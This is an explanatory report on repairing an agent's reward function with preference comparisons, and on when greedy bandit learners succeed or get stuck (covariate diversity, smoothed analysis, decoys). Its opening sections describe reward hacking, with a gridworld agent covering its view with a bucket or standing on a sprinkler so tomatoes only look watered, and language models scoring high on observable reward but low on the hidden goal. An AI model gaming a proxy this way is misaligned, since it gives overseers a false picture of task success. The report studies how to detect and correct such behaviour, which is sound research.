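# When feedback gathered without deliberate exploration is enough to correct an agent's objective

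## What does it mean to correct an agent's objective with feedback on its behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives a software agent a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximise the total. The rule rarely captures everything the designer wants. When the agent finds an unintended way to score well, the designer can rewrite the rule by hand, or show people examples of the agent's behaviour, ask which they prefer, and have a program revise the rule to match their answers. The second method requires choosing which behaviour to show. The easiest choice is behaviour the agent already produces, but this works only if that behaviour reveals the rule's faults.

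### The tomato garden

A toy problem from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this. An agent moves one cell at a time through a small garden laid out as a grid, and waters a tomato plant by stepping onto its cell. At every step, each tomato has a 3 per cent chance of drying out. The agent earns reward for each tomato that looks watered. One cell holds a bucket, and an agent with the bucket over its head sees no dry tomatoes, so it collects the maximum reward without watering anything. Later versions replace the bucket with a sprinkler cell, which makes every plant look watered while the agent stands on it.

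A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and a *trajectory* is the record of one run, which in the garden is 100 steps of positions and moves. A trajectory's *return* is the sum of its rewards, usually with later steps counting for slightly less. The count of tomatoes that look watered is a *proxy reward* because it stands in for the *true objective* of having the tomatoes watered. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the true objective.

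*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) judges how badly an agent does by comparing it with a *baseline policy*. By the paper's definition, an agent hacks its reward when training on the proxy leaves it with less true reward than the baseline earns. The proxy must also track the true reward within the baseline's own behaviour, since otherwise it was never a sensible proxy. The baseline for the garden was a policy trained on the true reward and then made to move at random a tenth of the time. It earned a true reward of 5.86, while an agent trained freely on the proxy earned 2.35.

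Recent language models show a similar gap without any training in the garden. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested several models on a text version of the garden. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the reward it could observe and 3.41 on the hidden measure of watering. The prompts never stated the goal, so some of that gap may come from confusion about the task.

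The version that matters most for correcting objectives comes from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025). It rearranges the tomatoes to make the task harder and gives true reward only for the first visit to each plant. The baseline policy learned in a garden with just a few of the plants, so it waters some tomatoes and misses others. This is realistic, since the baselines people have tend to be sound within their limits but far from the best possible.

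### From comparisons to a reward function

A *preference comparison* is a judgement of which of two behaviours is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which they preferred. In some domains people found comparing clips easier than giving scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

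To get from choices to numbers, these methods assume that a person's answers reflect an underlying reward plus some noise. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the returns of two trajectories, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose a run among the tomatoes has a true return of 5 and a run at the sprinkler has 3. The model predicts that a rater picks the tomato run about 88 per cent of the time. If the returns were equal, the probability would be 50 per cent, and if they differed by 5, it would be above 99. The prediction depends only on the difference, so returns of 105 and 103 would give the same probabilities, and no number of comparisons can determine the overall level of the reward. Christiano and colleagues set that level by rescaling their learned rewards to average zero. They also assumed that raters answer at random one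 time in ten, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

Fitting a reward function means using the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from the raters' answers. The program starts with a candidate reward function and computes the probability it assigns to each answer the raters gave. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of that probability (the cross-entropy loss), so an answer assigned 88 per cent adds 0.13 to the total and one assigned 12 per cent adds 2.13. The program then adjusts the reward function to reduce the total.

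Suppose the proxy rates the sprinkler run at 6 and the tomato run at 4. It then predicts that raters will favour the sprinkler run 88 per cent of the time, when in fact they favour the tomato run that often. To match the raters' choices, the sprinkler run's rating minus the tomato run's has to change from +2 to −2. The program can take four points off the sprinkler run, add four to the tomato run, or split the change between them. These repairs fit the labels equally well, but each may lead the agent to learn different behaviour the next time it trains.

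### The loop

One round of comparisons rarely finishes the job, since a retrained agent may find a fresh way to score well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore repeat the process, keeping the designer's proxy and learning a correction to add to it. In the garden it runs like this:

1. Train an agent on the latest version of the reward. In the first round this is the bare proxy, and the agent heads for the sprinkler. The policy that comes out of this step is the *current policy*.
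2. Sample trajectories from the current policy and from the baseline. In the garden they took 19 from each.
3. Pair every trajectory of one with every trajectory of the other, 361 pairs in all, and obtain a preference for each pair.
4. Refit the correction to all the preferences gathered so far.
5. Retrain on the corrected reward, and go round again.

In their experiments, a simulated rater generated preferences from the true reward using the Bradley-Terry model. Christiano and colleagues used much the same cycle, but started without a proxy and, in part of their work, used human raters. Training, comparing and refitting happened at the same time, and people judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the same rounds for language models, with a model's response to a prompt in place of a trajectory. (RLHF,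 or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name for this family of methods.) For language models, the training step often includes a *KL penalty*, which penalises the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of the baseline.

The reward determines the policy, the policy determines which trajectories raters can compare, and those comparisons determine the next reward. If no trajectory from the current policy or the baseline enters the top half of the garden, raters see no behaviour there, and an error in the reward for those cells can persist through every round.

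### Acting on the best guess, or acting to learn

Statisticians have studied this difficulty for decades in a simpler setting called the *bandit* problem, after the slot machine. A learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, or arms, and sees only the chosen arm's reward. In a *contextual bandit*, the learner first sees information about the case. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who reads a patient's record and picks a treatment. The doctor learns how that treatment worked, but not how another would have.

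A *greedy learner* always takes the option that looks best on the data so far. It may never retry a treatment that did poorly in its first few trials, however good that treatment is. *Deliberate exploration* means choosing an option at least partly for the information it will yield, even when another looks better.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) defines a learner's *regret* as the best expected reward available in each round minus the reward received, summed over all rounds. A learner stuck on an option that is worse than the best by 0.1 has a regret of about 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and 2,000 after 20,000. This is *linear regret*, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If regret grew only with the square root of the number of rounds, it might be 100 after 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01 per round. Such regret is *sublinear*, which means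 that the average loss per round falls toward zero as the rounds continue.

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that language-model training fits the contextual bandit closely, because the prompt is the context and the whole response is a single choice. The garden fits less neatly, because each move changes what the agent can do next, but one can still treat an entire policy as an arm. Preference feedback differs from the textbook bandit in that a comparison needs two behaviours. A rater who sees only sprinkler runs can rank them against each other but can't convey that all of them are bad. A baseline is useful mainly because it gives the rater a way to do so.

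Greedy learners can get stuck, but there are also reasons not to always explore. Bastani and colleagues note that it may be unethical to give a patient a treatment other than the one that looks best for them, and that in marketing a poorly chosen advertisement can lose a customer for good. Slivkins and colleagues add that the person who bears the risk seldom benefits, since what the learner finds out mostly helps later users. Exploration also takes engineering effort, and a platform cannot force people to try things when they make their own choices, as shoppers do.

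Few of these worries apply in a simulator, where no real patient is harmed, but labels still cost money. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated their raters because collecting enough expert judgements would have been prohibitively expensive. They also suspect that exploring can waste labels. In their insulin-dosing task, most possible treatment policies harm the patient, and comparing two harmful policies may reveal little about good care. Exploration is also not always necessary. Bastani and colleagues proved that a greedy learner with two options can do as well as an exploring one if the cases it receives are varied enough, a condition they call *covariate diversity*.

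### Where the next comparison comes from

When correcting a reward function, choosing between exploiting and exploring means choosing where to get the next pair of behaviours. The simplest method is to sample one behaviour from the current policy and one from a baseline, as in the loop above, or to sample both from the current policy. Neither option deliberately steers the agent to gather data. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *passive exploration* for sampling in which the only novelty comes from the policy's own randomness.

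*Active selection* means choosing more carefully which comparisons raters label. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different resamplings of the same comparisons, sampled many pairs of clips, and sent raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues' *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), one variant has a language model write several responses to a prompt and then picks two for comparison, favouring those that the current reward model rates highly. Such selection can make each label more informative, but it can't supply a clip from the top half of the garden if no sampled run went there.

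Generating new behaviour in order to learn goes further, because it changes what the agent does. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes a common method. The program looks for a reward function that fits the labels well and also gives a high return to the policy that is best under it, rather than the reward function that fits the labels best. When the labels leave the value of some behaviour uncertain, this biases the estimate upwards. The agent trained on that estimate then tries the behaviour, and raters see it.

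Authors do not use these terms consistently. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* uses "active exploration" to mean choosing among responses the model has already written, which this report calls active selection. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call comparing the current policy with the baseline a "targeted exploration strategy". A fuller version of their method can fall back on comparing the most informative pair of policies, which is deliberate exploration, but they switched this fallback off in their experiments. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether exploration is needed comes from these differences in terminology.

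### What counts as enough

Whether an objective counts as corrected also depends on how well the agent is expected to perform. The lowest standard is that the agent does at least as well as the baseline on the true objective, which rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for their loop once the policy stops changing between rounds. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that raters are noiseless and judge each run by how far it falls short of optimal play. The standard is only as demanding as the baseline. In Laidlaw and colleagues' garden environment, a policy with a true reward of 6 would pass against a baseline of 5.86, although an agent trained directly on the true reward reached 8.54.

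A stricter standard requires the agent to be *near-optimal*, within a small margin of the best any policy could achieve. Sublinear regret guarantees roughly this, though regret also counts every loss during learning. A hospital has to care about those losses, but a laboratory that trains in simulation and deploys only the final policy may not have to.

The strictest standard requires feedback to *recover the true reward wherever it matters*, meaning for every behaviour that a later round of training might settle on. Recovering it everywhere is impossible, if only because comparisons don't determine the reward's overall level and nobody will label every possible trajectory. An agent trained well on a reward that meets this standard will be near-optimal, and a near-optimal agent will at worst fall slightly short of the baseline. Neither converse holds. For example, an agent can behave well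 under a reward function that is wrong about places it doesn't visit.

That matters a great deal to someone who plans to train new agents on the same reward function, for longer or in a rearranged garden, but hardly at all to someone who wants one good policy. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, one learner saw many pairs in which the run that reached more tomato cells was preferred. It learned to reward every entry into a tomato cell, although the true reward counts only the first, and the agent trained on the learned reward stayed at a single plant.

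## When does a learner find the best action without ever exploring?

Bastani and colleagues prove that if patients differ enough from one another, the doctor in the bandit example can always prescribe the treatment with the better predicted result and still learn, at the fastest possible rate, which of two treatments suits which patients. The variety among patients provides the information that the doctor would otherwise need experiments to get.

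### The two-option theorem

A patient's record is a vector X of d numbers. Each treatment i has an unknown vector of weights β_i, and giving it to that patient yields a reward of Xᵀβ_i (each entry in the record multiplied by its weight, then added up) plus noise. The greedy learner estimates each treatment's weights by ordinary least squares, using only the patients who received that treatment. It then prescribes the treatment with the higher predicted reward. The other treatment yields no data that round, so its estimate does not change.

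Patients arrive independently from one fixed distribution. The theorem assumes that records and weights have limited size, with x_max as the greatest length of a record. It also assumes that near-ties are rare: the probability that the two true rewards differ, but by no more than κ, is at most a constant times κ. This is the *margin condition*, and it is standard in the field. The assumption that matters most is *covariate diversity*, which requires that for some λ0 above zero and every vector u,

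smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}] ≥ λ0.

The term 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} equals 1 for patients on one side of a line through zero and 0 for everyone else, so the formula keeps only the patients on that side. The smallest eigenvalue measures how much their records vary in the direction where they vary least. The condition therefore requires that patients' records vary in every direction on each side of any such line.

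Dividing lines matter because a greedy learner always uses one to assign treatments. If its current estimates are b₁ and b₂, it gives treatment 1 to patients with Xᵀ(b₁ − b₂) above zero and treatment 2 to those below. The line may be badly misplaced early on, but the condition applies to every line, including misplaced ones. The proof then has four steps.

1. **Both treatments stay in use.** No single record can contribute more than x_max² in any direction. For the average on one side to reach λ0, that side must hold at least a fraction λ0/x_max² of all patients. Exact ties aside, each treatment gets at least that share in every round, however bad the estimates are.
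2. **The data for each treatment stay varied.** A thousand identical patients would reveal one combination of the weights and nothing about the rest, so numbers alone aren't enough. Least squares depends on the sum of XXᵀ over the patients who received the treatment. After t patients, the smallest eigenvalue of that sum is at least λ0t/4, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in t.
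3. **The estimates converge.** Textbook results assume independent samples, but here earlier outcomes influenced who got which treatment. The proof gets round this because the noise in each new outcome still averages zero given everything that came before. The error in each estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√t.
4. **The losses add up slowly.** With errors of that size, the learner mostly goes wrong on patients for whom the treatments differ by about 1/√t or less. By the margin condition, such patients make up a fraction of about 1/√t, and each mistake costs about 1/√t. The expected loss in round t is therefore about 1/t, and summing 1/t over T rounds gives roughly log T.

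Goldenshluger and Zeevi showed in 2013 that no algorithm can beat a regret of order log T in this setting, so the greedy learner achieves the best possible rate. Without the margin condition, the greedy learner still converges, but its regret can grow as fast as √T, as can the regret of learners that explore. The constants can also be large. The leading term of the bound contains 1/λ0², so halving the diversity quadruples that term.

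### Adding an intercept

Suppose a patient's record has two entries, age and blood pressure, each coded +1 for high and −1 for low, and all four combinations are equally common. Each record X then has an equally common opposite, −X, with the same XXᵀ because the signs cancel. For any line through zero, at least one of X and −X is on the side that the formula keeps. That side therefore contributes at least half of E[XXᵀ], which here is the identity matrix, so the condition holds with λ0 = 1/2. Since x_max² is 2, the theorem guarantees each treatment at least a quarter of the patients.

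The actual share is one half. If treatment 1 looks better for an older patient with high blood pressure, it must look worse for a younger patient with low blood pressure, so no estimate, however wrong, can make a treatment look worse for everyone.

Most regression models, though, also include an intercept, a constant entry of 1 that makes each record (1, X₁, X₂). Its weight represents how well the treatment works on average. If u = (−3, 1, 1), then Xᵀu = −3 + X₁ + X₂, which is at most −1, so no patient has Xᵀu ≥ 0. The matrix is therefore zero, and no positive λ0 satisfies the condition.

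Suppose treatment A yields 0.5 for everyone and treatment B yields 0.7. The first few patients on B happen to do badly, and the fitted model predicts between 0.2 and 0.4 for B in all four groups, so every later patient gets A. Their results confirm the estimate of 0.5 for A, but no new results correct the estimate for B. The learner loses 0.2 per patient, or 2,000 over 10,000 patients. Slivkins and colleagues call a wrong model that persists in this way a decoy.

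Bastani and colleagues simulated both situations with 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with two options, three features and 10,000 rounds. When the contexts came from a truncated bell curve centred on zero, the greedy learner had lower regret than all the standard exploring algorithms in the comparison. When they added an intercept to the same contexts, the greedy learner's average regret grew linearly. It still succeeded on many problems, but its failures accounted for most of the average regret.

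The proof also depends on having only two options. With three, an option is chosen only if its prediction is higher than both of the others, and covariate diversity doesn't guarantee that this will happen for even one patient. If the estimated weights for the third option lie midway between those for the other two, its prediction is always the average of theirs and can never be the highest.

### Random noise instead of symmetry

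Covariate diversity implies that each option is better in a fixed share of cases, which rules out a drug that is better for everyone. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) found a weaker requirement in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*. In their model, each option has its own context vector, as when a lender chooses among several applicants. An adversary who has seen the whole history picks these vectors to make learning as hard as possible. Each coordinate then receives a little Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Studying the worst case after small random changes is called *smoothed analysis*. If a learner does well under it, any problem on which the learner fails must depend on a precise arrangement that slight noise destroys.

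The result depends on whether the options share their weights. If a single vector β determines the reward for all of them, the greedy learner needs no initial data, and its regret grows no faster than about √T. Every outcome is informative about every option, because the weights that apply to the applicant who got the loan also apply to those who didn't. The learner only needs enough variety, in all directions, among the contexts it chooses. Picking the best-looking applicant reduces that variety, because the winner tends to be one whom the noise pushed in the direction the current estimate favours, but Kannan and colleagues prove that enough remains.

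If each option has its own weights, the greedy learner needs a *warm start*, meaning some initial observations of every option. The number needed depends on the noise, the number of features and options, and the size of the weights, but not on how long the learner will run. With too few, the greedy learner has a constant probability of linear regret on some simple problems, even with the noise.

Any positive amount of noise is eventually enough for the learner to find the best action, but this may take a very long time if the noise is small. The regret bound is proportional to 1/σ², so dividing the noise level σ by ten multiplies the bound by a hundred.

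A bound of √T leaves open whether an exploring algorithm would do better on the same problem. *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can't do much better. The result holds when the shared weights are drawn from a known prior distribution, and it concerns *Bayesian regret*, which is regret averaged over that prior. The greedy learner updates its estimates in batches of rounds instead of after each one. It matches the Bayesian regret of any algorithm on any given problem, apart from factors that grow only as powers of log T.

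The proof shows that the greedy learner's data are rich enough to simulate what another algorithm would have seen. Suppose the other algorithm would have chosen a context x halfway between two contexts the greedy learner chose, with observed rewards r₁ and r₂. Because rewards are linear, the average of r₁ and r₂ has the right mean for x. It has half the variance, so adding artificial noise gives it exactly the distribution of a real reward at x. With enough varied contexts in a batch, the same method works for any x the other algorithm might choose. The greedy learner therefore has at least as much information as the other algorithm would have after somewhat fewer rounds, and it makes the best choice given that information.

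Raghavan and colleagues also found that the kind of noise matters. If there are few options and the noise is independent across them, the greedy learner's Bayesian regret is at most about T^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T. If the same noise hits every option, it cancels out of the difference between them and doesn't break up near-ties. On some problems of that kind, every algorithm has a regret of at least about √T, whether or not it explores, even with only two options and two features.

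Later work has widened the range of contexts in which greedy learning provably succeeds. Kim and Oh (2024), in *Local Anti-Concentration Class*, prove that regret grows only as a power of log T for Gaussian, exponential, uniform, Cauchy, Student's t and other context distributions. *Structured Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) sharpens the smoothed analysis for cases where the weights have a known structure. Ichikawa, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *New Classes of the Greedy-Applicable Arm Feature Distributions*, study linear problems in which most weights are zero. They show that contexts need not be symmetric about zero, and that a mixture of populations is sufficient if one of its components would be sufficient alone. All these results still assume that the reward is linear in the features.

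### Very many options

A greedy learner can also do well without contexts if good options are plentiful. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) study problems with k ≥ √T options, such as a shop with a huge catalogue. Their greedy learner tries every option once, then always picks the one with the highest average so far.

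Suppose each option either succeeds or fails, and the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an option's success rate is at least 0.9, there is at least a 20 per cent chance that its running average never falls to 0.8, no matter how often the learner picks it. If even one option's average always stays above 0.8, the learner will never pick an option whose average has dropped below 0.8, so it soon abandons the mediocre ones. The formula behind the proof guarantees that the chance of having at least one such option is at least about 10 per cent with 5 options and 87 per cent with 100.

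The learner may well discard the best option after an unlucky first try, but it loses little reward because others are nearly as good. For success-or-failure rewards, Bayati and colleagues prove that the greedy learner has the best possible regret, about √T up to logarithmic factors, when k is about √T. When k is larger, the learner should first pick about √T options at random and ignore the rest, since trying every option even once would lose too much reward. For a broad class of other rewards, including those with Gaussian noise, they prove only a weaker bound of about T^(2/3), but in their simulations the subsampled greedy learner still beat every exploring algorithm they tried. In *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021) reach similar conclusions, including for problems with a continuous range of options.

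This effect is distinct from context diversity, though the two can work together. Bayati and colleagues ran 8,000 rounds with 300 options, using real feature data from a letter-recognition dataset and artificial rewards. The greedy learner did well, even when they reduced the contexts to two dimensions, which left little diversity. It did much worse when they cut the number of options to 8.

### A test on more than 500 datasets

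Theorems about idealised contexts don't show how often real data are varied enough. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, tested this on 533 classification datasets. In 525, each example has one correct label; in 5, it can have several; and in 3, some errors are penalised more than others. To turn a dataset into a bandit problem, they showed the learner an example's features, let it pick a label and revealed the loss for that label only. All the learners used linear models.

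They compared greedy learning mainly with four methods that explore:

- *RegCB* picks the label whose cost could plausibly be the lowest.
- *Cover-NU* trains several policies and rewards them for differing from one another.
- *Bagging* trains several policies on different resamplings of the data and picks among their choices.
- *ε-greedy* acts greedily most of the time and picks a label at random otherwise.

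For each alternative, the table shows the number of datasets on which greedy learning did significantly better minus the number on which it did significantly worse. The table leaves out the three datasets with graded costs.

| Datasets and settings | Cost of right/wrong label | RegCB | Cover-NU | Bagging | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 held-out, mostly fixed settings | −1 / 0 | −7 | +10 | +50 | +54 |
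| 330 held-out, mostly fixed settings | 0 / 1 | −64 | −17 | +36 | +52 |
| All 530, settings tuned per dataset | −1 / 0 | −30 | −93 | −22 | +58 |
| All 530, settings tuned per dataset | 0 / 1 | −124 | −150 | −75 | +5 |

The first row supports the paper's headline finding that greedy learning came a surprisingly close second to RegCB, even though it has no exploration mechanism. The other rows make this result look fragile. The two ways of coding the cost carry the same information, yet greedy learning did significantly better with the first coding on 136 datasets and significantly worse on 42. Bietti and colleagues suggest that learners are often wrong at the start, so the first coding gives them a more realistic initial guess. Tuning each method to each dataset also favours the exploring methods, perhaps because greedy learning has fewer settings to tune.

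The mix of datasets also helped greedy learning. Of the 525 datasets with a single correct label, 404 have only two labels, the case that Bastani and colleagues' theorem covers. On the 89 held-out datasets with three or more labels, greedy learning's lead of 10 over Cover-NU became a deficit of 6. The datasets were also stationary, whereas many real applications change over time. Bietti and colleagues think diversity in the contexts may explain the good results, but they didn't measure it. They note that random tie-breaking and noise from the step-by-step updates may also have added some exploration.

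Low regret also doesn't mean that the data are useful for other purposes. Bietti and colleagues used the greedy learner's logs to estimate how well choosing actions at random would have done, and the estimates were poor because the logs concentrate on the few actions that good policies take. The most accurate estimates came from ε-greedy, which had some of the worst regret.

A dataset on the blood thinner warfarin also shows that a learner can have low regret without full knowledge. Bastani and colleagues had learners choose among three dose levels, with a reward of 1 for the correct level and 0 otherwise. The high dose was right for very few patients, and the greedy learner never prescribed it. It still had the lowest regret over the patients available, because the other methods lost more reward by trying the high dose than they gained from learning about it. With more patients, the exploring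 methods would eventually have overtaken it. The ranking would also change if mistakes on high-dose patients counted more than other mistakes.

### What the condition would mean for feedback on agents

None of these theorems is about agents that train on a learned reward, so applying them to such agents is only an analogy. In language-model training, the prompt is the context, and covariate diversity would mean that prompts vary so much that the current reward model, whatever its errors, still rates each kind of response best for some of them.

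Suppose the reward model rates short answers too low. If the error is large for essay questions and small for arithmetic, the language model will still answer some arithmetic questions briefly, raters will see those answers, and their labels can correct the error. If the reward model instead subtracts the same large amount on every prompt, the error acts like the intercept in the medical example. Short answers then score worse than long ones on every prompt, so the language model stops writing them, and collecting more prompts doesn't help.

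Varied start states could help more than varied prompts in a setting like the tomato garden. An agent that starts in the top half of the garden acts there even if the learned reward for those cells is far too low. Raters can then judge that behaviour, although they may see only the agent leaving.

The results of Kannan and colleagues suggest that a reward with few shared parameters would also help. If the learned reward depends only on a handful of features, such as the number of plants watered, then labels from the bottom half of the garden also correct the reward in the top half. If the reward has a separate value for every cell, labels from one cell don't correct the others, and the learner would need something like a warm start. Runs from a baseline policy might provide one, but only for the cells that the baseline visits. The drawback of shared parameters is that a feature that leaves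 out something important causes the same mistake everywhere.

The analogy is weakest where an agent's own choices determine what it sees next. In the theorems, the next patient arrives regardless of what the doctor prescribed for the last one, but an agent that walks to the sprinkler and stays there no longer encounters varied situations. The form of the feedback also differs. Bastani and colleagues extended their two-option theorem to yes-or-no outcomes that follow the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry model, but each of those outcomes concerns a single option rather than a comparison of two.

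Bayati and colleagues' result that a large catalogue favours a greedy learner depends on good options being common. Good policies often aren't, so the enormous number of possible policies may not help a greedy learner. In the insulin-dosing task of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, most possible policies harm the patient, so a random sample of a few hundred might not contain a good one.

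## When does a learner that never explores get stuck?

Suppose option A succeeds 70 per cent of the time and option B 40 per cent, and a greedy learner tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher average. With probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, A fails and B succeeds, so A's average is 0 and B's is 1. Later failures pull B's average down toward 0.4, but that one success keeps it above 0, so the learner never tries A again and loses an average of 0.3 successes per round. This possibility alone adds 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036 per round to the expected regret, or about 360 over 10,000 rounds, so expected regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

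### More initial data, and a little optimism

Trying each option more often at the start is an obvious remedy, but the learner will still abandon A if A's average falls below B's and stays there. This can happen even when some tries of A succeed, so the probability that ten tries of A all fail, 0.3¹⁰ or about 6 in a million, understates the risk.

Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, worked out how likely this is. Their setting is a website where each customer reads all earlier reviews, picks one of two products and leaves a review. If every customer picks the product with the better average, the customers together act as a greedy learner. Suppose the site starts with N₀ reviews of each product and the true success rates differ by Δ. Then

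P(nobody ever picks the better product) ≥ (c₁/√N₀) · exp(−c₂N₀Δ²),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on how far the success rates are from 0 and 1. The proof combines two pieces of bad luck. The better product's first N₀ reviews average below some threshold, and the worse product's running average never drops below a slightly higher one. These events concern different products, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply.

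If Δ is no more than about 1/√N₀, the exponential factor is roughly constant and the bound shrinks only as 1/√N₀, so quadrupling the number of initial reviews only halves it. For larger Δ, the exponential factor makes the bound shrink much faster. With rates of 0.7 and 0.4 and 100 reviews each, for example, N₀Δ² is already 9. A large initial sample therefore protects a greedy learner against big mistakes much better than against small ones.

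A mildly optimistic learner can also get stuck. Banihashem and colleagues let each customer score a product by any number within √(η/n) of its average, where n is its number of reviews and η is fixed. With η = 1 and 100 reviews, the score can be up to 0.1 above or below the average. The probability of failure is still at least about e^(−O(η)), however many customers arrive. An abandoned product gets no new reviews, so the upper limit on its score never rises. Standard exploring algorithms avoid this by making η proportional to log T, where T is the total number of customers, so the limit is higher when the learner will run for longer.

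Pessimistic customers score each product below its average, and further below when it has few reviews. This further disadvantages the abandoned product, and the lower bound on failure is the same as for greedy customers. But regret grows only as log T if even a small constant share of customers are optimists, who use a bonus of order √(log T/n), and the rest keep their scores within the same range. The optimists collect enough reviews of the better product for the others to recognise it.

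A learner can also get stuck when each person uses a product several times and could explore for their own benefit. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies visitors who each make m choices in a row, such as someone trying several prompts on an AI system. They start from a shared prior and plan their m choices optimally, but care only about their own results. If each try has a small cost, visitors still abandon the better of two options with positive probability, whether they care about their total, their best or their worst result. Once an option looks so bad that even m − 1 successes in a row wouldn't make it look better than its rival, no visitor has a reason to start on it. The proven probability of failure shrinks exponentially in m, so long visits may help a good deal.

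### Decoys

The two options above are unrelated, so the learner can't learn about A from B's results. Often a learner knows something about how the options' rewards are related. Slivkins and colleagues represent any such knowledge as a list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. In every round, the greedy learner finds the candidate that best fits its data by least squares and takes the option with the highest reward under that candidate.

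Suppose the list has two candidates:

- *f\**, the truth, gives A 0.7 and B 0.4.
- *f′* gives A 0.3 and B 0.4.

A learner that starts with *f′* picks B and expects an average reward of 0.4, which is what it gets. The two candidates differ only in the reward they predict for A, so no amount of data on B can separate them. A candidate is a *decoy* for the truth, as *f′* is here, if its top-ranked option has a lower true reward than the best option and it predicts the top-ranked option's reward exactly.

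Now suppose *f′* is the truth. A learner that starts with *f\** picks A, expects 0.7 and gets 0.3, so it soon switches. Whether a learner gets stuck can therefore depend on which candidate is true, even when the list of candidates is the same.

The opposite condition is *self-identifiability*. A suboptimal option is self-identifiable if every candidate that assigns the option its true reward also rates some other option higher. A problem is self-identifiable if all its suboptimal options are. For example, if the learner knows that the success rates of A and B add up to 1.1, it can try B enough times to learn that B's rate is 0.4 and infer that A's is 0.7.

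A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. If a suboptimal option fails the test, then under some candidate that option has its true reward and is also the best option, so the candidate is a decoy. Conversely, the option that is best under a decoy always fails the test.

### Why decoys decide the outcome

Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy learner has sublinear regret for every set of starting data if and only if the problem has no decoy. If there is a decoy, regret is linear for some starting data, such as a single try of each option. The basic version of their result assumes finitely many options and candidates, a single best option under each candidate, and normally distributed noise.

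The important quantity is the *function gap* Γ, the smallest nonzero difference between the true reward of any option and what another candidate predicts for it. In the example it is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With K options and T₀ initial rounds, expected regret after t rounds without a decoy is at most

T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t).

The proof shows that the learner can't keep choosing a bad option:

1. Suppose it has chosen a suboptimal option many times, on the order of (K/Γ²) log t. The option's average reward is then very probably within Γ/2 of its true mean.
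2. Any candidate that is wrong about this option is off by at least Γ, so its prediction is at least Γ/2 from the average. Over that many rounds, its squared errors add up to more than the total for the true reward function.
3. The best-fitting candidate must therefore be right about this option. By self-identifiability, it rates another option higher, so the learner doesn't choose the bad one again.

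When there is a decoy, the proof shows that two chance events can together trap the learner permanently. The first is that the single initial try of every option, except the one that is best according to the decoy, gives a result within Γ/2 of the decoy's prediction, where Γ is now the decoy's own function gap. The second is that the running average of results from the decoy's best option stays within Γ/2 of its true mean forever. If both happen, the decoy fits the data better than any other candidate, so the learner takes the decoy's best option, which only produces more data that the decoy predicts correctly. The two events are independent and each has positive probability, so the learner stays trapped with some probability p > 0. Expected regret is then at least p times the loss per round times the number of rounds.

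With infinitely many candidates, Slivkins and colleagues prove that the learner succeeds if every candidate that is *approximately* right about a bad option also rates it as bad, and fails if there is a decoy whose slightly altered versions are all candidates too. Some problems meet neither condition, so the answer is less complete than with finitely many candidates. In this setting, a trapped learner may also keep changing its fitted reward function while always taking the same option, so a changing estimate doesn't mean it has escaped.

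### Where decoys are common

Decoys often exist even under strong assumptions about the rewards. Suppose a machine has two switches, each set to +1 or −1, and the reward is the sum of each setting times an unknown weight. The true weights are 0.6 and 0.3, so the best choice is +1 on both, for a reward of 0.9. A learner that estimates the weights as 0.2 and −0.1 sets the first switch to +1 and the second to −1, expecting 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The actual reward is also 0.3, from 0.6 − 0.3. Each choice of settings reveals only one combination of the weights, and the true and estimated weights give the same value for this one. This is a *linear bandit* (linear rewards without contexts), and Slivkins and colleagues show that almost all such problems have a decoy.

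The same is true of *Lipschitz bandits*, in which the learner knows only that similar options have similar rewards. For any mediocre option with a reward above zero, there is a reward function that peaks at that option and falls steadily on all sides. This function satisfies the smoothness assumption and gives the mediocre option its true reward, so it is a decoy.

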